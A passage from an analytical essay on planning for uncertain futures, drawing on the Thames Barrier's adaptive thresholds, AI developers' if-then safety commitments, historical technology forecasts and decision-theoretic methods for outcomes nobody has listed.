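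*An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the thresholds in the 2012 plan. The water levels are measured from the national reference point for heights and have a 0.1% chance of being reached or exceeded in any year.

| What the agency monitors | Threshold | Work to finish before then |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme water level at Southend, near the sea | 5.24 metres | Raise the downstream defences by 0.3 or 0.6 metres |
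| Average number of barrier closures | 50 a year | Raise the upstream defences by 0.5 metres, and later by another 0.5 |
| Extreme water level at the barrier | 6.5 metres | Improve or replace the barrier and raise the downstream defences by another 1 to 1.5 metres |

Closures are limited because engineers need time to maintain the gates. With higher walls upstream, operators can let more high tides through and close the gates less often, which keeps the barrier reliable for longer.

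The plan also has deadlines, which are estimates of when the river will reach the thresholds. The deadlines may move if projections change, but the required heights will stay the same, according to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. The agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

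These reviews have changed the timetable. In 2016 the sea at Southend was rising by about 4.5 millimetres a year, slightly faster than the plan had projected, and the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) judged a much faster rise unlikely. The 2021 monitoring review found that the rise had accelerated over the last few decades. In 2023 the agency completed its first full update. It moved the deadline for the first raising of the upstream defences from 2065 to 2050, as its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* records, and the deadline for choosing the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040.

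Faster sea-level rise only partly explained the 15-year change. In *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, Brand and Haigh describe a new model that simulates many possible sequences of tides, storms and river flows. It accounts for tidal cycles lasting several years, whose peaks would increase the number of closures. The threshold of 50 did not change, but the agency now had a better idea of when the barrier would reach it.

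In 2012 the agency favoured two options, upgrading the existing barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. The full review found that the costs and benefits of all the options had become much closer, so the agency kept them all open. It therefore wants to secure the right to use every site it might need until it chooses, even though land in the estuary is in high demand. One option, storing flood water on marshes, would work only if flood forecasting becomes more reliable, so choosing it now would mean relying on an improvement that nobody has made yet.

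In August 2026, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that senior officials had told ministers the Thames Barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, rather than in 2070. A new barrier would cost at least £20 billion and could take up to 30 years to build.

On the existing timetable, a choice in 2040 followed by 30 years of work would deliver a new barrier just in time for 2070. If London needs it by 2060, the work may have to start by 2030, and if London needs it by 2050, the work should have started in 2020. An upgrade might be quicker than a new barrier, and 30 years is an upper estimate, but the present barrier opened in 1984, 31 years after the flood that prompted it.

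The same report projected 50 closures a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls. If that is right, the agency could act too late even though it chose a sensible thing to monitor and has been monitoring it.

### If-then commitments for AI

Some AI developers have made plans with the same structure. Holden Karnofsky, in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), describes promises of the form "if a test shows capability X, then we will have safeguard Y in place". In one of his examples, the capability is guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and the safeguard is reliably preventing users from getting that guidance. The developer does not need to forecast when an AI system will gain the capability.

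Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them, but it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. Planners with long lead times should likewise act on such possibilities without waiting for confirmation.

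In a rewritten policy that took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The new policy relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports, in which Anthropic sets out its safety plans and assesses the risks from its models.

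A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company pauses while its rivals continue, the dangerous capability may arrive almost as soon, and from a developer with weaker safeguards. London does not have this problem, because no other city gains an advantage when London stops to build a flood barrier. Planners should also be open to revising an adaptive plan when they learn that a measure will not work.

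But Anthropic changed what it had promised to do when the threshold arrived, whereas the Environment Agency brought its deadlines forward and kept the heights of its walls. Outsiders can rely much less on a commitment that a company can withdraw when keeping it becomes expensive. A law or an agreement between several developers would be harder to withdraw, and would also reduce the disadvantage of pausing alone.

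Measurement is also harder for AI. Anyone can count how often the barrier closes, but a tester may miss a capability because they haven't found the right way to elicit it. A developer may also discover that a model has crossed a threshold only after training it. By the formula above, the trigger has to be well below the dangerous level, because capabilities can change quickly and good safeguards take a long time to build. A trigger that low will also produce more false alarms, and each one gives the developer a reason to relax the rule.

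### Futures missing from the list

Planners who don't use probabilities still have to choose which futures to consider, and that choice can determine the result. If the health ministry had not thought of an unfamiliar virus, its regret table would have had only two columns. The largest regrets would have been £40 billion for the minimum, £4 billion for the stockpile and £15 billion for the factories. The ministry would have chosen the stockpile, and the calculation would not have shown the danger.

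Running more cases does not account for a factor left out of the analysis. RAND could have tested the water plan in 200,000 futures, but if it had varied only the same six factors, none of those futures would have included a seventh.

Someone can also manipulate the result by adding a future. Suppose an official who prefers the stockpile proposes an influenza pandemic in which the flexible factories fail completely. The minimum plan would cost £60 billion, the stockpile £20 billion and the factories £71 billion. The largest regret for the factories rises to £51 billion, so the stockpile wins with a largest regret of £45 billion, however unlikely the new future is. To reject the proposal, somebody has to judge how likely that future is, as Tetlock and colleagues said of far-fetched disaster stories.

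Supporters of Robust Decision Making can reply that a single forecast leaves out even more futures, and that a published list lets critics see what is missing. RAND's study of terrorism insurance is a good example. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee covering insurers' losses from very large attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that without the guarantee Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack.

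RAND ran its model through thousands of combinations of 17 factors, varying compensation for uninsured losses from nothing to the full amount. Lempert and colleagues found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money under a very wide range of assumptions. The two agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any other level of compensation.

This only partly answers the objection, because critics could have questioned the assumption RAND varied but can't point out a hazard that nobody has conceived of.

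### Signals that nobody monitors

A trigger works only if planners monitor the right thing. A developer that tests its models for knowledge of weapons may miss a different kind of danger.

Planners can partly avoid this problem by monitoring effects instead of causes. The water agency checks the gap between supply and demand, which will widen in a drought, but also if an aquifer becomes polluted or for a reason nobody listed. Monitoring barrier closures has the same advantage. A government worried about new technology could likewise monitor unexplained failures in hospitals and power grids, without specifying what might cause them.

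Planners who monitor effects detect harm only after it has begun. That is soon enough to respond to a slow water shortage, but too late for a sudden catastrophe. They would need to prevent the catastrophe or have enough resilience to recover from it.

Regular reviews also help, because they happen even when nothing has reached a trigger, and reviewers can add new things to monitor. *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (University of Southampton, 2021) describes the Environment Agency's 2021 review, which the university helped with. The review covered ten indicators of change, from sea level to property. But a five-year interval between reviews that suits an estuary may be far too long for AI.

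### The Collingridge dilemma

Adaptive planners wait for information before they make expensive commitments. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the danger of waiting in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many other things depend on it that changing it has become slow and expensive.

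The Environment Agency faces a similar problem with land. It does not yet know where it will need to build, but if it waits until 2040 to find out, someone else may have built there first. Securing all the possible sites is close to what Collingridge recommended, which was to favour decisions that people can later correct and to keep alternatives available. The agency pays for some land it will never use, but it can still build where it later learns it needs to.

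AI developers can do something similar by releasing a system in stages on their own servers, where they can restrict it or switch it off. They lose this control if they publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because other people can then copy and run it. Testing before release also eases the dilemma, since the developer learns something about the dangers before anyone depends on the system. But the developer learns much less from testing about what millions of people will do with the system, which becomes clear only once they use it.

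Keeping a system easy to switch off is of little use if its developer has too much to lose by switching it off. Anthropic gave up little by promising to pause in 2023, when the most dangerous capabilities still seemed some way off. By 2026 it had far more evidence about what its models could do, but it also had competitors it was unwilling to fall behind.

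## How often have forecasters missed the technologies that mattered?

Studies that score old forecasts leave out important technologies that the forecasters never mentioned. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this gap in their study of military technology and ask other researchers to examine the missed technologies.

Accuracy is different from coverage, the share of important new technologies that forecasters anticipated:

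accuracy = forecasts that came true ÷ all forecasts

coverage = important technologies that forecasters anticipated ÷ all important technologies that arrived

An accuracy of 76% on Kott and Perconti's 81 forecasts is equivalent to about 62 correct ones. Suppose each of the 62 described a different important technology. With the same 76% accuracy, forecasters would have foreseen 86% of the important technologies if they missed ten others, but only 38% if they missed a hundred.

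Even high coverage can mislead, because it gives every technology the same weight. A general in 1935 who foresaw faster bombers, heavier tanks and radar, but not the atomic bomb, would have missed the weapon that mattered most. Kott and Perconti excluded nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from their study, so their result does not measure how well forecasters predict the weapons that could kill the most people.

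### Kind, timing and consequence

How often forecasters have missed important technologies depends on what counts as foreseeing one. Forecasters foresee a technology in kind if they describe roughly what it will do, in timing if they expect it at about the right date, and in its consequence for safety if they recognise how it will change the dangers people face.

Planners can start research if they know only what kind of technology to expect. They also need a rough date to decide when to build defences, and an understanding of the technology's consequences to know what to defend against. A forecaster can be right about one of these and wrong about the others.

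### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned leading futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from a remarkable success to a baffling mistake. He counted about 45% of the forecasts as accurate, meaning that their average rating was in the top two grades.

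The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst included human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap ground-based missile defence. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, and those about computers and communication did far better than the rest.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, thought this method reasonable, so he did not rescore the forecasts and instead examined how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds that imply probabilities of up to 83%, so they presumably thought each item on the main list was even more likely. Muehlhauser concluded that they were hugely overconfident.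 These forecasts, like the others he studied, have no baseline.

Most of the forecasters' mistakes were in expecting too much. The economist John Kay thinks that anyone in 1966 who extrapolated past progress would have expected too much change in materials, transport, medicines and daily life, and too little only in electronics.

The forecasts about computers and communication pass the tests of kind and timing but gave little indication of the consequences for safety. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that copied itself from machine to machine and disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The danger came from connecting computers cheaply, which combined two of Kahn and Wiener's most successful forecasts, and someone who read both entries in 1967 could easily have missed that danger.

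The list also had gaps. Kahn and Wiener expected useful new species of plants and animals, but they had no entry for splicing genes from one organism into another, which biologists achieved in 1973. This omission did little harm. The biologists themselves saw the possible dangers, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules, when few laboratories could yet do the work. People can sometimes deal with a missed technology after it arrives, if it spreads slowly and its inventors warn of the dangers.

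### What US intelligence analysts expected by 2020 and 2025

The US National Intelligence Council publishes a long-range report every four years. Its 2004 report looked ahead to 2020 and its 2008 report to 2025.

Both reports warned about a pandemic. In 2004 the council reported that some experts thought a new one was only a matter of time, and that it could halt travel and trade for an extended period. In 2008 it described a new and highly transmissible respiratory illness, and named the SARS coronavirus as a possible source. It suggested that the disease would probably first appear in a place such as China or South-East Asia, where many people live close to animals. The 2008 description closely matches the kind of pandemic that began in 2019.

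The council did much worse on timing. It considered what would happen if a pandemic emerged by 2025 but did not say how likely that was. In 2021 it conceded, in *Global Trends 2040*, that it had "lacked a full picture of the breadth and depth of [a pandemic's] disruptive potential". Its worst case in 2008 had included hundreds of millions of deaths, far more than COVID-19 caused, so it had foreseen that an extremely deadly disease would disrupt society. It had not fully appreciated how much disruption a less deadly one could cause.

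Its record on technology is more mixed. In 2008 the council also published a study of six civilian technologies that might affect American interests by 2025: treatments for ageing, energy storage, biofuels, clean coal, service robots and everyday objects connected to the internet. Better batteries became important, but clean coal did not live up to expectations. The study had no separate heading for artificial intelligence or social media. Some uses of AI belong under service robots, but a program that writes software or answers questions about virology does not fit well under any of the six.

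In 2004, the year Facebook began, the council had come closer to predicting social media. It expected the internet to help people form communities across borders, and thought these communities might make it harder for governments to reach a consensus. That was a good forecast of one consequence, but the council did not describe the companies or the algorithms that would later determine what billions of people read.

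Drones were a different kind of problem because the technology already existed. The United States had been firing missiles from them since 2001. The danger changed as drones became cheaper, and by the early 2020s soldiers in Ukraine were destroying tanks with small drones that cost a few hundred dollars each. An analyst could have listed armed drones as a threat for twenty years without preparing for an enemy that had thousands of them.

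The National Intelligence Council says it aims to help people prepare for a range of possible futures rather than to offer a specific prediction, so it would be unfair to grade every scenario in its reports as a forecast. But a report that describes more futures gives readers less guidance about which to prepare for, even though it is more likely to include the right one. When the 2012 report appeared, The Washington Times (2012) expected much of it to be either too obvious to be useful or wrong.

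### The Wells memo

In April 2001 Linton Wells, a Pentagon policy official, wrote a one-page memo about how often defence planners had been surprised. Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defence, forwarded it to President George W. Bush, as Rumsfeld recounts in *Planning for Uncertainty*.

Conversable Economist's *Difficulties of Making Predictions* (2018) reprints the memo, which goes through the twentieth century decade by decade. A British planner in 1900 would have regarded France as the enemy. By 1910 France was an ally and Germany was the enemy, and by 1920 Britain was in a naval arms race with the United States and Japan, its wartime allies. In 1930 British planners assumed there would be no war for ten years, and the Second World War began nine years later. Wells ended by saying he did not know what 2010 would look like, except that it would be very little like what people expected,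 "so we should plan accordingly".

The memo is good evidence against planning for a single enemy but weaker evidence about technology, because most of the reversals it lists are political. The exceptions include the internet, which Wells says almost no one had heard of in 1990, and the arrival of atomic weapons by 1950.

Wells also chose details that emphasise change. An American planner who assumed in 1950 or 1960 that the Soviet Union would still be the main rival twenty years later would have been right. A memo about what had stayed the same could have made the century look fairly predictable.

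Rumsfeld thought that planners could foresee some things. In *Testimony of U.S. Secretary of Defense Donald H. Rumsfeld* (2004), he recalled telling other defence ministers at a NATO meeting in June 2001 that nobody had mentioned Iraq at Dick Cheney's confirmation hearing in March 1989. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. But he also told the ministers that it was easier to anticipate how enemies would attack than who they would be, or where and when they would strike. He expected attacks on computer networks and terrorist attacks on people where they lived and worked.

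Al-Qaeda attacked the United States three months later. Rumsfeld had foreseen this kind of danger, but he testified that he knew of no intelligence from roughly the previous six months that terrorists planned to fly airliners into the Pentagon or the World Trade Center.

### Sudden jumps in technology

Another way to look for missed technologies is to search for breaks in past trends, since a forecaster who extrapolated the trend would have missed whatever caused the break. AI Impacts (2015), a research group that studies the future of AI, did this for 38 measures of technological progress, in an investigation that it continued to update until 2021. For each measure, the researchers estimated how far a new record was ahead of the earlier trend and converted the difference into years. With a straight-line trend, the calculation is

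size of jump in years = (new record − value expected from the trend) ÷ yearly progress before the jump

If the record length for bridges had been growing by 2 metres a year, a bridge 100 metres longer than expected would be a jump of 50 years' progress.

| Event | What improved | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of sending a message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
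| Paris Gun, a German long-range cannon, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per unit weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| R-7, the first intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
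| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

AI Impacts found ten events that each caused a jump equal to more than a century of progress, and these jumps remained clear after robustness checks. Another 53 events caused smaller or less certain jumps. Twenty of the 38 measures had at least one jump of more than ten years of progress, and 12 had a large and robust one.

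The researchers deliberately looked for measures that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures do not show how often technology jumps in general. They describe their result as a loose upper bound for similar trends. The number of jumps also depends on the curve used to represent earlier progress. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships had eleven jumps of between 10 and 100 years against a linear or exponential trend, but none of more than ten years against a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply.

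A sudden jump in technological progress can still be foreseeable. Engineers had been trying publicly to lay the Atlantic telegraph cable, so an investor could have foreseen faster messages even though they could not be predicted from past ship speeds. In such cases, planners can learn more by asking what engineers are building than by extending a trend line.

Some important technologies do not cause a large jump in the trends used to measure progress. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that led many researchers to adopt deep learning in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in error rates. Penicillin did not put the decline in American syphilis deaths more than ten years ahead of its trend either. Someone who monitored only these trends would have had little warning of how much AI research or medicine was about to change.

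### The atomic bomb

The jump of about 7,000 years was in the energy an explosive releases for its weight. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, according to Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 about 5 million times. No reasonable error band around the earlier trend would have included these figures. The change was much less clear in other respects, and AI Impacts found only weak evidence about whether nuclear weapons were cheaper per unit of explosive power.

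Yet H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), three decades before anyone built one. He imagined a war in the 1950s in which aircraft drop them on cities. He had learned about the energy inside atoms from a popular book on radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy. He got the physics wrong, since his bombs burn for days instead of exploding in an instant, but he foresaw that such weapons could destroy cities and make war intolerable.

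In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reasons, because the methods then available used far more energy than they released.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, was in London when he read a newspaper report of the speech. He had also read Wells's novel. He soon realised that if an atom could absorb one neutron and release two, each of those could split another atom and the reaction would multiply. He applied for a patent in 1934 and tried to keep the idea secret. The British War Office saw no need for secrecy, but the Admiralty agreed to it in 1936.

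Szilard did not know which element would sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Experiments in Berlin in December 1938 led to the discovery that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them, and less than seven years later the United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb.

Wells had therefore foreseen the type of weapon and many of its consequences, and his date was only about a decade too late. Rutherford did not foresee even the type of weapon, although it was only twelve years away and he understood the nucleus better than almost anyone alive. A government adviser in 1933 would still have had good reason to trust Rutherford over a novelist and a refugee with an untested idea.

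The case also depends on the date of the forecast. Wells was writing after the discovery of radioactivity in 1896, and a novelist in 1890 would have had nothing comparable to work from. Rule Forty-Two's *Welcome to the Future* quotes the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that Galileo could have imagined a helicopter but would have been baffled by a nuclear reactor. Clarke also said that nobody had imagined or predicted X-rays before their discovery. These examples fit Popper's argument about discoveries, but people may still be able to anticipate an invention once someone has made the discovery behind it.

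### Whether being on a list is enough

People had forecast pandemics, attacks on computer networks and atomic bombs before they became urgent. An optimist can conclude that planners missed them because they did not read widely enough or take the warnings seriously. The remedy would then be to consult more people, including novelists and refugees.

Hindsight bias makes this argument look stronger than it is. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it ended. Those who were told the ending rated it as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. A historian who starts from Hiroshima will find H. G. Wells, who imagined atomic bombs decades earlier, but has no reason to look for the novelists who imagined weapons that nobody built.

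Even H. G. Wells was a poor forecaster overall. In 1901 he wrote that he could not imagine a submarine doing anything but suffocating its crew and sinking. By 1917 German submarines were sinking enough ships to threaten Britain's food supply.

Clarke's list of inventions that people had long expected shows the same problem. It includes flying machines, submarines and telephones, but also levitation, teleportation, immortality and communication with the dead. A planner who took every item seriously would have wasted a lot of money.

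A long list of possible dangers can offer little protection if planners don't know which are more likely. Suppose a safety agency lists 100 dangers, five of which will occur within twenty years, and it can prepare for only ten. If it has to choose the ten at random, there is a 58% chance that it will prepare for none of the five.

But the agency doesn't have to spend the same amount on every danger. A listed danger with a 5% chance of occurring justifies a precaution if the harm prevented would be more than 20 times the cost. In the 1930s, a government could have paid for Szilard to test the elements one by one for a small fraction of the cost of a weapons programme. Listing a danger can therefore be enough to justify research or monitoring, but an expensive defence requires better evidence about the date and the likely harm.

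Nobody can yet reliably estimate how often forecasters miss important technologies, because there is no agreed list of the technologies that mattered. Without such a list, people can choose examples that suit their case. Muehlhauser found that in most arguments about long-range forecasting, optimists cite successes and pessimists cite failures.

The National Academy of Engineering's *The Past Half Century of Engineering* (2015) comes closer to the right method by starting from the greatest engineering achievements of the twentieth century and asking which of them people could have foreseen. For instance, people could have predicted highways from cars, and household appliances from electrification. However, this method relies on people who already know about highways and appliances to judge how obvious they once were.

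In a better study, researchers would choose technologies by their later effects on safety, then search only documents written before a fixed date. They would record every other technology the same forecasters expected, including those that never arrived. They could then calculate both the share of important technologies that were forecast and the share of forecasts that came true, with separate scores for the kind of technology, its timing and its consequences. In the cases above, forecasters most often got the kind right. They were much less reliable about the date and about how the technology would change the danger, and a planner needs to know both before paying for an expensive defence.

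## Comparing plans when some outcomes have not been thought of

Planners compare plans using a list of possible outcomes, and the history of missed technologies suggests that a twenty-year list will be incomplete. If a missing outcome would only cancel a plan's benefits, the planner has overestimated the plan. The omission is more serious if the outcome would turn those benefits into harm, because the planner may then have chosen the wrong plan.

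### Events that cancel a plan's effect

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2022) models the milder problem by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. One is public health work in poor countries, and the other is pandemic research, which might make humanity very slightly more likely to survive the next thousand years. If the research succeeds, its benefit lasts until some later event makes it irrelevant. For example, a war might destroy the civilisation that the research had saved. The benefit might also end once enough time had passed that, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species would have evolved and built a civilisation.

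If such events occur at random at a constant yearly rate r, the chance that none has happened after t years is

chance that the effect survives = e^(−rt)

Tarsney's model starts a thousand years from now, but planners can adapt its formula to a twenty-year plan. Suppose a government trains hospital teams to deal with outbreaks. A later government might disband them, or an international treaty might oblige every country to train such teams anyway. After either event, the plan would no longer make a difference. If such events occur at a constant rate of r per year, and the plan would otherwise bring the same benefit every year, its expected benefit over twenty years equals (1 − e^(−20r))/r years of full benefit.

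| Yearly rate r | Chance that the effect survives 20 years | Equivalent years of full benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 18.1 |
| 5% | 37% | 12.6 |
| 20% | 2% | 4.9 |

The factor e^(−rt) is always positive, so it can reduce a good plan's value almost to zero but cannot make the plan harmful. It can, however, change which of two plans is better. Over twenty years, a plan that prevents 100 deaths a year with an annual cancellation rate of 20% would prevent about 490 deaths, while one that prevents 50 a year with a rate of 1% would prevent about 910.

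Tarsney's own comparison is just as sensitive to the rate. In the version of the model where people settle other stars, and on deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the research, the research does more good than the health work only if r is below about 0.0135% a year. If people stay on Earth, r has to be more than ten thousand times lower.

Planners who do not know r should average the survival chances, not the rates. If r is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, the chance that the effect survives twenty years is the average of 82% and 2%, or 42%. Using the average rate of 10.5% would give 12%. Tarsney points out that the lowest plausible rate matters more as the horizon lengthens, because an effect that has lasted a long time is probably one of the durable ones.

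In Tarsney's model, whether a plan helps or harms depends on two quantities: how much it changes the probability of the outcome it aims for, and how much better that outcome is than the alternative. He notes that the change in probability could be negative, but assumes that nobody would consider a plan unless they expected the change to be positive. An outcome that nobody has thought of can make that expectation wrong. He leaves this problem for later research.

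### A moth and a power station

In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist in Australia who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it, or keep digging up the plants by hand. She considers two possibilities, that the moth will eat the cactus and that it won't, and concludes that at worst she will waste some money. She has not considered that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself.

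In the real case, the moth destroyed the cactus in the 1920s. Australia was less lucky with the cane toad, which growers released in 1935 to eat the beetles in their sugar cane. The toad failed to control the beetles and became one of the country's worst pests.

An unimagined effect can also favour a plan. When Iceland built its first hydroelectric plant in 1904, the alternative was to import coal. Steele and Stefánsson think it safe to assume that the decision-makers did not consider coal's effect on the climate. Scientists had already discovered that human activity might warm the planet, but few other people knew of this until the 1970s. Building the plant was therefore a better decision than anyone in Iceland had reason to believe.

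Steele and Stefánsson use "limited awareness" for any possibility that a person would have needed more evidence or more thought to take into account when making a decision. The term covers both ideas that nobody has had yet and familiar ones that the person forgot.

### Adding "something not on my list"

A planner who knows that a list is incomplete can add a catch-all hypothesis to it. Let c be the probability of the catch-all. Let D be plan A's average advantage over plan B in the listed outcomes, and U its average advantage in the unlisted ones. Then

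A's overall advantage = (1 − c)·D + c·U

If D is positive, A remains the better plan unless U is below −D(1 − c)/c. Suppose a health ministry calculates that flexible vaccine factories would prevent 2,000 more deaths than an influenza stockpile in the outcomes it has listed. If c is 10%, the stockpile is better only if the factories would lead to more than 18,000 additional deaths, on average, in the unlisted outcomes. If c is 20%, the figure is 8,000.

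U measures a difference between the plans, so a disaster that would kill a million people under either plan adds nothing to it. The ministry need not abandon its ranking because of a possible unimagined disaster unless it suspects that the choice between factories and a stockpile would affect how bad that disaster is.

Both c and U are hard to estimate. People normally revise the probability of a hypothesis by asking how well it predicts what they have observed. This works for influenza, which predicts certain symptoms and a certain pattern of spread, but "something else" makes no particular predictions. A strange observation should probably raise c, but nobody can calculate by how much. The value of c also depends on how broadly the list describes each outcome. U is even harder to estimate, because the ministry would have to average the effects of its plans over events it cannot describe.

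### Estimating how much is still unseen

In some circumstances, people can estimate the probability of something new from the record. Alan Turing devised a method while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is

probability that the next case is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of cases

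To see why this works, we can remove one case at random from a file. No other case of its kind will remain only if that kind occurred exactly once. The chance of picking such a case is the number of kinds seen once divided by the total number of cases. If the next case comes from the same source, it should have about the same chance of being of a new kind.

Suppose a safety agency has records of 200 serious accidents at chemical plants, and 12 kinds of accident appear only once. The estimated probability that the next accident will be of a new kind is 12/200, or 6%. The chance that at least one of the next twenty will be of a new kind is 1 − 0.94^20, or about 71%. The agency could use this figure to decide how much of its budget to keep for accidents that fit none of its procedures.

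The method assumes that past and future accidents are independent draws from a fixed set of kinds with constant probabilities. This is roughly true for an industry that uses the same equipment for decades. New technology breaks the assumption because it adds kinds of accident that could not have occurred before. Even a complete record of computer attacks from 2006 would have contained no sign of the hidden instructions that can now mislead AI systems. If few kinds of attack had appeared only once in that record, the estimate would have suggested that the list of kinds was nearly complete.

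The estimate also depends on how finely the agency categorizes accidents. It is 100% if every accident is treated as unique and zero if they all go in a single category. The method also ignores severity, so a new kind of minor leak counts as much as a new kind of catastrophe.

### Ord's estimate of 1 in 30

There are no records from which to calculate how often the worst catastrophes occur, so Toby Ord relied on judgement. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unforeseen human-made risks at about 1 in 30 over the next hundred years. He defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or some other permanent destruction of humanity's potential. His estimate equals the one he gave for engineered pandemics and is more than thirty times his estimate for nuclear war.

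Ord thinks that scientists asked in 1930 to list the existential risks of the next century would have missed most of the human-made risks in his book. He sees no slowdown since then in how quickly people discover or create new risks, and human power is still growing. He concludes that people will probably face further unforeseen risks, some of which could be serious. He presents all his estimates as rough orders of magnitude that could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of 1 in 90 to 1 in 10 for unforeseen risks.

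This is a good argument for expecting new dangers, but it does not imply any particular probability. Since 1930, people have invented several ways civilisation might end, and none has ended it. A reader could accept everything Ord says about the scientists of 1930 and still put the risk at 1 in 300. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can give useful probabilities even for the known risk from AI.

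If the risk were constant over the century, 1 in 30 would come to about 1 in 150 over twenty years. A planner could use that as the value of c for existential catastrophes, but would still need a value for U. Ord says little about which plans would help against unforeseen risks, except that the risks may become less likely if people take humanity's future more seriously in general.

### When the list gets longer

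During a twenty-year plan, the planners will think of possibilities that were not on their original list, and they need a way to fit these in with what they already believe. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, under which a person who becomes aware of a new possibility should preserve the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones.

Suppose a health agency thinks the next pandemic will be either influenza, with a probability of 60%, or a coronavirus, with 40%. Someone then points out that it might be an engineered pathogen, and the agency gives this a probability of 20%. Under the rule, the other two must share the remaining 80% in the old ratio of three to two, so influenza falls to 48% and a coronavirus to 32%.

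The rule is attractive because learning of a third possibility often gives us no reason to change how we compare the first two. But Steele and Stefánsson argue that it fails in some cases, because a new idea can support one of the old ones more than another. Imagine engineers investigating a power cut. The control logs contain commands that no operator remembers giving, so the engineers think sabotage is three times as likely as worn equipment. Then a colleague raises a possibility they had not thought of, that a maintenance program might have issued the commands after a worn sensor sent it a false reading. Worn equipment now explains the logs as well as sabotage does, so it would be unreasonable to keep the ratio at three to one, as the rule requires.

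Steele and Stefánsson therefore accept that growing awareness can change a person's beliefs in radical and unpredictable ways. This means that adding new hazards to an old plan may require revising the rest of it. If the engineers had based their spending on the original ratio, they would need to reconsider how much to spend on guards as well as find money for sensors.

### Preparing for ideas that have not arrived

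People can often predict that they will think of new possibilities, even though they cannot predict which ones. Steele and Stefánsson's main example is solar radiation management, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight away. Even its supporters admit that scientists cannot yet predict all the consequences of using it globally. A government considering it could therefore expect to learn of effects that nobody has thought of yet.

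Steele and Stefánsson argue that such a government should reason in almost the ordinary way. Under the rule they call Awareness Reflection, a person's present beliefs should match the average of the beliefs they expect to hold later. Suppose officials expect ten years of research to leave them either 80% or 20% confident that the method is safe, with equal probability. They should be 50% confident now. If they say 75%, they are ignoring doubts they already expect to have. Steele and Stefánsson support the rule with a Dutch book argument, which shows that a person who breaks it would accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

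Planners can use the same reasoning to value flexibility. Suppose a project would bring a benefit of 100 without serious unforeseen harm and a loss of 200 with it, and officials put the chance of such harm at 30%. On average, the project is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200, or 10. Suppose a version that they could stop as soon as the harm appeared would cost 20 more, reducing the benefit to 80, but would lose only 50 if they had to stop. That version is worth 0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 50, or 41. The officials can prefer it without knowing what the harm would be.

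Officials still have to estimate the 30% and the 200. Steele and Stefánsson suggest looking at how often similar decisions in the past had unforeseen consequences, and how bad those were. Before releasing a moth, officials could examine earlier releases of foreign species, but there are far fewer precedents for cooling a planet. The calculation also depends on being able to stop, and if a project to reflect sunlight stopped suddenly, the planet would warm very fast.

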